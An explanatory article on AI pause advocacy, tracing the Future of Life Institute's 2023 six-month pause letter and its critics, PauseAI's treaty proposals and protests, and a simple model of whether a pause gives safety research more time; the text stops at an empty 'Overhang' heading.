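# Pause advocates on time for AI safety research: from the 2023 FLI open letter to PauseAI

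## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

An AI pause is a deliberate stop to the training of more powerful AI systems. Advocates argue, among other things, that AI safety research has fallen behind and that a pause would give it time to catch up. The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology. In it, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Later proposals went further. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded two months after the letter, wants an international pause with no end date, and in 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Opponents reply that a pause would be useless or harmful, and some add that it would hold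 back safety research too.

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. In March 2023 the leading one was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on the 14th. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, and for a model like GPT-4 it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research tries to make them behave as intended and to detect when they do not. It includes alignment research, which tries to get a system to act on the goals and values its makers intend.

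### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its letter 22 March, about a week after GPT-4's release, and newspapers reported on it on the 29th. Two days later, FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its own staff had written the text. They had also consulted the heads of several AI-focused NGOs and experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner in Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The other signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it.

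FLI asked for a fairly narrow pause, covering only training runs for systems more powerful than GPT-4, which only a handful of companies could attempt. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. All other AI work could continue, including general research and the use of products already on the market. FLI also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced efforts might need independent review before training new systems, and might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for training. FLI believed that point had come.

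The institute wanted the six months used for two things. First, companies and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols for advanced AI, with outside experts auditing the result, and any system that followed the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Second, AI research and development would shift towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned. Only the second gives time to safety research in the ordinary sense, and it takes up a single sentence of the letter. But the protocols depended on that research, because nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a successor to GPT-4 was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Auditors would have had little to audit against until the research produced results.

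The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had modest expectations of what six months could achieve. It wrote in the FAQ that its "central hope" was for competing companies to stop and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It believed that the companies would like to pause but kept going because of competitive pressure, which a joint public commitment would relieve. The letter also listed governance measures such as dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm. FLI conceded that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that the pause would direct political will towards it.

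On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute expanded the governance list into a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which made seven recommendations, including one on funding for safety research. FLI contrasted the nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate from *Time* magazine that about 100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety, though it thought that figure was probably too low. It asked governments to significantly increase public funding for alignment, robustness (reliable performance in unexpected circumstances) and interpretability (making a model's internal logic understandable). If governments built national AI laboratories, as advisers in Britain and the United States were then proposing, FLI wanted at least 25% of the resources to go to technical safety projects.

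Government funding was the most concrete thing FLI proposed for safety research in 2023, and it did not require a pause. A government could fund the work while training runs continued, and new money would take much longer than six months to produce trained researchers and results. FLI argued for combining the two because a pause "would hold the moving target still" while slower institutions got started. In the paper, FLI also changed its request to a development pause that lasts until laboratories have protocols that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter's "at least" six months had left room for both a fixed pause and one that ends when a condition is met.

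### Who signed, and what they meant by it

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. FLI reported over 20,000 in its April paper and more than 30,000 in September, and its page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Some early names were false, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before its release, that people had maliciously added names, and that it had since tightened its checks. The letter most needed the agreement of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet, but Communications of the ACM noted that their chief executives did not sign.

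Signing the letter did not always mean supporting a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories about this for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 emails in all, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

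The signatories in the sample signed anyway, more because of the audience they hoped to reach than because of the proposal. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators because he thought they would bring about change and a thousand signatures would not. Others hoped to get the public's attention. Everyone in the sample thought AI development was moving too fast, but they were less sure what they wanted for research. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), favoured strong regulation of industry but insisted that it should not inhibit research, and he called this a quandary.

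The sample is small and lopsided, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. About a quarter of their emails brought a contribution, and people with MIT addresses were more likely to be emailed. The sample reveals little about the thirty thousand people who signed later. (Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000, well above FLI's own figure, perhaps because FLI was still checking names.) But the experts on the early list gave the letter its standing, and if so few of those who answered expected a pause, the number of signatures is weak evidence that the field wanted one and better evidence of alarm about the speed of AI development.

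### The critics

Some of the angriest criticism came from people FLI had cited. The letter's first footnote refers to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four replied, in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the harms of AI are already here and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulation to address transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking to tell real media from synthetic, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *A misleading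 open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that misinformation, effects on labour and safety are all real risks, but not in the way FLI implied.

FLI answered in the FAQ that it took present harms seriously, had supported measures against them, including the EU's AI Act, and saw no need to choose between the two sets of problems. This reply addresses the charge of indifference, but not the narrower point that pausing larger training runs does nothing about systems already in use, which could have gone on discriminating or misinforming during the six months.

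LeCun, whose name had appeared on the list without his consent, and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, both argued against the proposal in an online discussion on 7 April. VentureBeat reported that it drew thousands of viewers. Ng (2023) summarised their objections in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*. They thought the fears behind the letter were unrealistic and a pause was unworkable without government intervention, which would be worse for competition and innovation. They also thought that any pause would delay useful products and achieve little, because six months is a small part of the decades Ng thought it would take to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at almost any task).

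FLI argued that a pause was workable because training a frontier model takes an enormous quantity of chips from a highly centralised supply chain, so governments can monitor computing power more easily than talent, data or algorithms. It also disagreed about timing, assuming that AGI was possible and nearer than many had expected, though it admitted that it might be wrong. Ng's last argument depends heavily on AGI being decades away, because six months is a larger share of the remaining time if AGI is closer.

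In the discussion, LeCun also argued that governments should regulate products but not research, because stopping research would cut off knowledge that could make the technology safer. He said nobody can design seatbelts for a car that does not exist. FLI had partly addressed this objection by allowing work on existing models to continue, so researchers could have spent the six months studying GPT-4. But studying GPT-4 would not help if what they needed to know appeared only in the next, larger model.

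Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with parts of the letter's spirit but complained on 13 April that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", Digital Trends reported. He added, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues FLI had left out. By then FLI had provided some of the missing detail in its FAQ, where it proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for a model's power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

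FLI never put a number on "more powerful than GPT-4", and it would have struggled to, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The chart in FLI's policy paper relies on an outside estimate. Altman's complaint was fair, though only his company had the figure needed to locate the line exactly.

The GPT-4 threshold also drew a charge of favouritism. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that a ban on more powerful models would mainly restrict OpenAI, while its rivals could keep improving theirs. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may be true for most laboratories, but the reply is awkward given FLI's hope that safety protocols and regulators would begin to catch up in the same six months.

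Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, argued in *Time* on 29 March that the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite pause because solving alignment might take decades and a sufficiently intelligent misaligned system could kill everyone. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quotes Bengio's remarks at FLI's press conference, where he said that six months would not be enough for society to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere". He expected more ambitious proposals to follow. In effect, Bengio largely conceded Yudkowsky's objection, since neither he nor FLI defended six months as the time that safety research would need.

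### What companies did in the six months

On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained of "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". The six months ended on 22 September, and the institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* concluded that a pause "never materialized" and that competition had, if anything, intensified.

OpenAI, FLI's main target, said it was not training a successor to GPT-4. An early version of the letter had claimed that GPT-5 was already in training. "We are not, and won't for some time," Altman said on 13 April, calling the letter "sort of silly" on that point, Gizmodo reported. In May he told a Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. In June the company was still far from starting, according to Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023). If all this is accurate, then for half a year or more OpenAI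 did roughly what FLI had asked of it.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI held off on training GPT-5 because FLI had asked. Altman gave other reasons. In April, he said he thought the era of ever larger models was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways" (BigDATAwire, *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models*, 2023). He also said that a GPT-5 run needed a lot of preparation. Such preparation continues between runs, which is one source of overhang, where progress stored up during a pause comes out quickly afterwards.

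Other companies were training models. Google's (2023) summary of its May 2023 developer conference keynote described Gemini, its next-generation model, as "still in training". Google did not say how Gemini would compare with GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell whether the training run broke the letter's terms. In July, Musk announced his own new AI company, xAI. He was the letter's most famous signatory, and his foundation had been FLI's largest listed donor in 2021.

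OpenAI's gap was not a pause by the letter's own conditions. Altman's statements were public, but nobody outside could verify them. The gap did not include all the key actors, since Google carried on. Companies and independent experts also did not use it to write shared protocols under outside audit. The name "GPT-5" is also a poor measure of a pause. OpenAI did not release a model under that name until August 2025, but it released several stronger models in between, and nobody calls those two years a pause.

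OpenAI did do safety work between training runs. In *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the U.S. Senate's record of the May hearing, Altman says OpenAI spent "well over 6 months" after GPT-4 finished training on finding harms, addressing them and deciding what standards the model should meet before release. That was as long as the pause FLI wanted, but it came before the letter, and OpenAI set the standards itself. At the same hearing, Altman asked for much of what FLI wanted from governments: an agency to license the most capable systems, safety standards and independent audits.

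Governments responded more than companies did, at least in talk. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a coming summit in Britain. But Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who had signed the letter, notes in the same document that no new laws had passed and that nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up.

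FLI's theory was that competition kept companies from slowing down and that a joint commitment would remove the pressure. That pressure remained in 2023, so one company's interval between large training runs, while its rivals kept working, did not test the theory. The interval shows that a gap in training can pass without any change in what researchers work on, but it does not prove that time does nothing for safety research. A pause gives safety research time only if somebody moves people and computing power to it during the pause, and in 2023 nobody had agreed to do that.

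## The open-ended pause: PauseAI's demand and campaigns

The protest movement PauseAI campaigns for an open-ended pause, which would last until someone meets a stated condition, such as showing that more powerful systems would be safe. If nobody meets the condition, the pause never ends. FLI's letter appealed first to companies for a six-month pause, but PauseAI wants a treaty that binds every country, with rules that would apply well beyond the handful of companies the letter covered.

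FLI has since moved closer to this position. Its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. FLI would lift the prohibition only once most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed within months, over three times the total for the 2023 letter. But the statement sets no threshold, whereas PauseAI drew its line at a model that already existed. Nobody agrees on which training run would count as developing superintelligence, so a company could train its next model and deny that the prohibition applied.

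### The proposed treaty

In a proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked the United States, or even just California, to stop at once. It did not expect any country to hold back for long while rivals carried on, so it also asked for a treaty that all UN members would sign, with an international agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval for every training run above a certain size, and again before releasing the model. PauseAI's example threshold was one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is very low. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion, so the agency would have to examine runs that a university group can afford.

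A stricter rule would ban training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless "their safety can be guaranteed". It would apply to any model that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, or is expected by its developers to be more capable than GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

To catch secret training runs, PauseAI proposes inspecting data centres and chip factories, tracking chips, monitoring energy use and finances, and encouraging whistleblowers. Like FLI, it relies on the chip supply chain being concentrated enough to monitor. In December 2025 it called a protest in Amsterdam against ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, the protesters demanded that ASML supply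 only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence.

PauseAI concedes that control over chips will weaken as training gets cheaper, and that training a superintelligence might one day cost only a few thousand dollars. It therefore wants limits on publishing better training algorithms and on improving hardware. In 2024 it compared such a publication ban to the ban on illegal pornography; by 2026 it was using a more flattering comparison, to biosecurity. Unlike a six-month pause, one that might last decades probably needs these limits, and it would restrict academic papers and chip design as well as a few giant training runs.

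The pause might also last for ever. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem "may be unsolvable", in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". Even a solution would not be enough without democratic control over the result. But PauseAI does not say what evidence would count as a guarantee of safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys existing agreements because it was still unclear which conditions should decide when such limits are relaxed. Ending the pause also depends on safety research. The agency would hold periodic meetings about progress in that research, but PauseAI assigns the research no money, staff or computing power.

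After three AI summits produced nothing legally binding, PauseAI (2025) asked for a faster treaty-making process in which no single country had a veto. It also said the involvement of both the United States and China was crucial. These positions conflict, because if a treaty needs both countries, either can block it by staying out.

By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had added its own veto, which would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, and object to the values or instructions its operators gave it. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British chapter, explains in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that countries that fear missing out on the benefits could use the veto to bargain for a fair share. In Miller's summary, the agency would control any superhuman system before its deployment and could use it to enforce the treaty. This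 would give one institution enormous power, with the coalition veto as the main check on it.

### What a line at GPT-4 means now

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice PauseAI's limit, so the rule would have covered GPT-4 itself. In February 2025 PauseAI replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. OpenAI had reported almost exactly that score for GPT-4.

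By then the three tests were already giving different results for the same model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters and roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, both under the limits. But V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, so only the capability test would have stopped it, and a regulator would have had to predict that score before training began.

A stop at GPT-4 would have frozen the frontier in 2023, but frontier models are now far past GPT-4, and PauseAI's rule restricts new training without requiring anyone to delete a finished model. Companies that already have much stronger models would keep them, while no one, including newcomers, could train even a cheap model of 2023 quality without a guarantee of safety. Countries that are behind would therefore have an obvious reason not to sign.

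Still, one argument for a low threshold is that better algorithms get more out of each operation, so a limit that was cautious in 2023 becomes looser every year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, has drafted a treaty with a lower limit than PauseAI's. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft requires monitoring above 10²² FLOP and prohibits any training above 10²⁴, a tenth of PauseAI's figure. It also prohibits post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10²³. Miller writes that PauseAI UK generally defers to groups such as MIRI for treaty texts and enforcement details, so PauseAI's own thresholds are perhaps best read as rough proposals.

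### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Meindertsma ran a Dutch software company and became worried about AI after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He put his job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. For its first years it was a loose network of volunteers on the chat platform Discord, with a leadership group of around twenty. Maxime Fournes, who had worked as a machine learning engineer, including in quantitative finance, joined in November 2023 and spent two years building up the French chapter, unpaid. He became chief executive in December 2025, and Meindertsma stayed on as unpaid chairman of the board.

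Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, was working on wild-animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities when FLI published its letter. Polls on the letter persuaded her that the public would support a pause, and she began organising protests, then went on to lead PauseAI US. The level of support in polls depended on the question. PauseAI quotes figures of 64% and 69% for the American public. Rethink Priorities, which used a more neutral wording, estimated in 2023 that 51% would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and these figures don't show how many people would vote on the issue.

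Outsiders easily confuse PauseAI with PauseAI US. PauseAI's *About Us* lists Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters, but Miller describes PauseAI US as fully independent and says the two collaborate only informally. The other chapters adopt a common charter and use the name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. The two organisations differ little on policy, since both want an international treaty. In *Pause World*, Elmore argues that even a treaty between the United States and China alone would be an improvement and a base to expand from.

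Both organizations are small. Going into 2025, PauseAI US planned to spend about $260,000 a year on salaries for quarterly protests, monthly leafleting and some lobbying. In May 2026 FLI published a $200,000 grant to it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). FLI was now funding a campaign for a much longer pause than the six months its 2023 letter had asked for. The grant equals about a third of what PauseAI outside the United States had to work with in three years, which was under $600,000 according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). They put the minimum it needs to survive at $300,000 a year and warned that the money would run out in October.

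### From a handful of protesters to hundreds

PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023, drew a handful of people. Britain's first, outside Google DeepMind's London office that year, drew two people, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). After that, PauseAI timed its protests to government summits on AI. Members protested outside Bletchley Park in November 2023, and in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024. In June 2025 they returned to DeepMind's office for what was then their biggest protest. A commenter on Miller's article estimated that about 75 people came.

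In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament with Stuart Russell as the main speaker. Eight members of the parliament attended. Five days later, on 28 February, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. About half came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's present harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Fournes telling the crowd that "we do not agree on everything" but that they had all concluded AI should slow down, which is a much weaker demand than a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes write that at the assembly afterwards, people who had come because of present harms came to support a pause of their own accord. But in a comment under their article, a director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people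 who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI.

Public attention surged in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of extinction. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. The chapter protested at Downing Street that month and marched there from the BBC's headquarters on 21 November.

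Reports of the November turnout differ. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives around 1,000. That article was published two weeks after the march, is about another group's march, and mentions the number in passing without a source. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, published the day after the march, is better evidence and reports hundreds of marchers. A second report from the Turkish news agency, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, also gives hundreds and includes interviews with marchers. One of them, a 33-year-old named Chris, wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people can do it safely.

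The count matters because PauseAI UK is relying heavily on growth. Miller claims that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 in February, that rate gives about 700 by 21 November, and a turnout of "hundreds" may or may not have reached that number. The commenter on Miller's article objects to the starting figure, because only about 150 of the February marchers came with PauseAI, and thinks the earlier protests were too few and too uneven to show an exponential trend. The protests were certainly growing, but tens of thousands of sign-ups in September led to at most about a thousand marchers in November.

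### How protest is supposed to produce a treaty

Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and no voter has ever written to her about the issue. They say they encountered this problem at their Brussels conference, where Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. Protests and letters are meant to supply that support by showing politicians that some voters care enough to remember the issue at an election, which would make it politically feasible to act on the same briefing.

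For a treaty they think five conditions must hold:

- a visible public mandate;
- agreement among experts and other elites that a pause is the responsible choice;
- political will in several major powers;
- a technical framework ready for use;
- the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action.

PauseAI works on the mandate, the political will and the readiness for a crisis, and leaves the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations.

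The argument is convincing about one hesitant legislator but weaker on how the United States and China would come to sign. PauseAI's strongest chapters are in Europe, its American namesake is outside its control, and da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that it has no organised presence in Asia. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but these precedents do not help much either. Hardly anybody stood to profit from blinding lasers, and industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals. Da Rui and Fournes more or less accept this. They note that governments agreed on a moratorium on human cloning without a mass movement, and argue that AI needs such a movement because the incentives to continue are much stronger.

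So far the movement can point to little influence on policy. Its strongest example involves Google DeepMind. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter in which about sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. *Time* reported that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but Miller does not show that it did, and early access for testers is much less than a pause.

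PauseAI also emphasises remarks made in Brussels by Brando Benifei, one of the parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act. Da Rui and Fournes report that he suggested extending the act's code of practice towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. Miller, describing the same conference, reports that he argued the code can cover the use of models inside AI companies. Only the conditional restrictions would resemble a pause, and in either account Benifei was just making a suggestion. In London, PauseAI UK helped to organise a parliamentary debate in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches. It is currently asking Parliament for two modest measures, a law on liability for AI and a way to report novel AI cyberattacks.

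Miller hopes that a disaster short of extinction will bring a million people to Westminster and force the prime minister to open negotiations. The commenter gives the trend in attendance a 50% chance of holding, such a disaster a 10% chance of happening, and a government response a 10% chance, for a combined chance of 0.5%. These are guesses, and Miller could reasonably reply that a disaster would make a response more likely. But in September 2026, PauseAI had a small version of the moment it had been preparing for, and it gained new members but did not get negotiations.

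### Law-breaking and violence

PauseAI keeps to legal protest, and has lost some of its most determined activists as a result. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded the group Stop AI in California, broke with PauseAI because they believed the danger justified civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Da Rui and Fournes defend the rule on strategic as well as ethical grounds. PauseAI's protests are meant to show politicians how many ordinary voters are worried, and a movement with a reputation for sabotage would frighten off those voters. They call an association with violence "catastrophic" unless the movement cuts its ties quickly.

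In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home. PauseAI condemned the attack, but it revived an argument about the movement's language. Critics say talk of extinction radicalises people, because someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may see violence against its chief executive as self-defence. PauseAI's language is strong. Fournes has described a race against people building "a God-like entity that will basically most likely kill everyone".

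Warnings can also become more alarming when they are repeated. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Foot's article gives the figure as 10% "by the end of the decade", which shortens the period from ten years to three or four. Miller told Foot that without a pause even 10% was "somewhat optimistic".

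But Hubinger works for an AI company, so frightened people would still hear the warning if protesters stopped giving it. Da Rui and Fournes argue that worry about AI is spreading anyway, and that without an organised peaceful movement people will express it in more hostile ways. Their argument is plausible, but it also serves people who are raising money for such a movement. One attack is too little evidence to tell whether PauseAI turns more people towards violence or away from it. PauseAI can control whether it states the odds and the dates accurately, and whether it keeps giving frightened people something legal to do.

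## The argument that a pause gives safety research time

Meindertsma wants a pause mainly for the sake of the people who work on AI safety. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), an interview from April of that year, he said he wanted to "buy that group of people time" and called this his primary reason for pausing. He and Elmore make the case piecemeal, in articles and interviews, but it comes down to five premises:

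- Safety research is behind capabilities research.
- It needs calendar time before dangerous systems arrive.
- A pause delays those systems.
- Safety research continues during the pause.
- Faster progress after the pause does not cancel the gain.

Meindertsma argued for most of this in *Time* in 2023 with Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform public debate about existential risks. They called alignment an open scientific problem and pointed out that nobody could make even existing models reliably do what people wanted. They argued that competition made things worse, since Google had released PaLM 2, its rival to GPT-4, without mentioning safety tests like OpenAI's. They thought alignment research had to come before superintelligence because people usually solve problems by trial and error, and a first uncontrolled superintelligence might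 leave nobody to try again. In their view, a pause would delay such a system because only large companies and data centres could train the leading models, and governments could adjust the compute threshold as algorithms improved.

Elmore defended the other two premises in early 2024, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. She said that the pause PauseAI wants would exempt safety work, and that progress would not catch up afterwards. But she was less firm about the exemption when the host asked what would happen if regulators could not tell safety research from capabilities research. She replied that if the two are really that muddled, perhaps nobody should do either. The pause would then also stop the safety research it is supposed to help.

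Elmore accepts that because she has other reasons for a pause. Governments are slow, and she wants them to have time to pass laws and to work out what people will do if AI takes their jobs. She also thinks people may discover that superintelligence can never be safe, in which case the right decision is never to build it. She suggested taking perhaps as long as a century to find out. Unlike passing laws, that discovery would depend at least partly on progress in safety research, because someone would have to try to make superintelligence safe and fail.

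Some people at AI companies accept the argument's first premise. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time and that developers who do not have enough of it will fail. Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2026 that slower capability gains could give alignment, interpretability and testing another year or two. The disagreement is mostly about whether a pause would delay dangerous systems, whether safety research would continue during it, and whether the gain would last.

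### Research that more people cannot speed up

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI explained why safety research might not catch up even if governments paid for more safety researchers. He was answering researchers who said their work did good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He was not arguing for a pause.

Soares imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anything that brings AGI two years closer would leave too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

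One commenter objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to divide up. Engineering, the commenter said, is easier to speed up with more people, as governments have shown in wartime. Another commenter replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could work on the details at once after somebody invents a framework. Both can be right, since they describe different stages of research. If so, the case for more calendar time depends on how much of the remaining work is still at the stage that is hard to divide.

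AI systems that do research complicate the argument further, because they may do in weeks what takes people years. Carlsmith expects a lot from automated alignment research, but notes that the amount of time these systems have still matters.

Soares's example also weakens the case for short pauses. Six months is 2% of a 25-year piece of work, so a pause of that length would help only if the work were nearly finished. Anyone convinced by his example has a reason to prefer PauseAI's open-ended pause to the six months FLI asked for.

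### Equal slowdown

Equal slowdown is the claim that slowing capabilities research slows safety research in the same proportion, so stopping one would stop the other. Dangerous systems would then arrive later, but with no more safety research done, so the delay would gain nothing.

A simple model shows what has to be true for a pause to help. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and neither PauseAI nor its critics have proposed it. Suppose a pause lasts *P* years, and safety research meanwhile runs at a fraction *f* of its normal speed. The pause then yields *fP* years' worth of normal research. Afterwards, capabilities research goes faster than it otherwise would, which wipes out a fraction *h* of the delay. That costs safety researchers *hP* years they would have had at normal speed. The net gain, in years of normal safety research, is

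*P*(*f* − *h*).

If safety research continues at 80% of its usual speed during a six-month pause (*f* = 0.8) and later catch-up cancels a fifth of the delay (*h* = 0.2), the gain is 6 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 3.6 months of research. If safety research drops to 20% of its usual speed and catch-up cancels half the delay, the result is 6 × (0.2 − 0.5), a loss of 1.8 months. In the second case, dangerous systems still arrive three months later, but with less safety research done than if nobody had paused.

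Under equal slowdown *f* is zero, so a full pause adds no research time, and any catch-up afterwards makes it a net loss. Critics don't need to prove that the slowdown is equal, because a pause fails to add research time whenever *f* is smaller than *h*. Advocates can admit that a pause would slow safety research considerably and still defend it, as long as little of the delay is lost afterwards.

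*f* could even be greater than one if companies moved people and chips from capabilities to safety. In Gan's model, an AI company normally spends half its computing power on capabilities research and 5% on safety. In one version of a pause, safety gets both shares, or 55%, which is eleven times its normal amount. Safety research would not speed up elevenfold, but the gain could easily outweigh whatever the pause made harder. Somebody would have to require the transfer, though, and PauseAI's proposal does not.

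An open-ended pause lasts until the safety work is done, so its length depends on *f*, the speed of safety research during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed. If the remaining work would take ten years at normal speed, the pause has to last 10/*f* years, which is 12.5 years at *f* = 0.8 and 50 years at *f* = 0.2. PauseAI accepts that a pause might last forever if alignment is unsolvable, but at *f* = 0 it would last forever even if alignment were solvable, because nobody would be making progress on it. Meanwhile, existing models would stay in use. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, which stops during a pause, from the danger of having current models around, which accumulates every month. A pause in which nobody learns anything only adds to the second danger.

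Nobody knows how much work remains, either. Gan's scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and requires safety research to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57. That takes at least 17 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, and 34 months if the research is half as productive as assumed. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity, so the same pause could be more than long enough or far too short.

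The size of *f* would depend mainly on whether safety researchers need new frontier models to make progress. Critics such as the AI researcher Nora Belrose believe they do.

### Overhang

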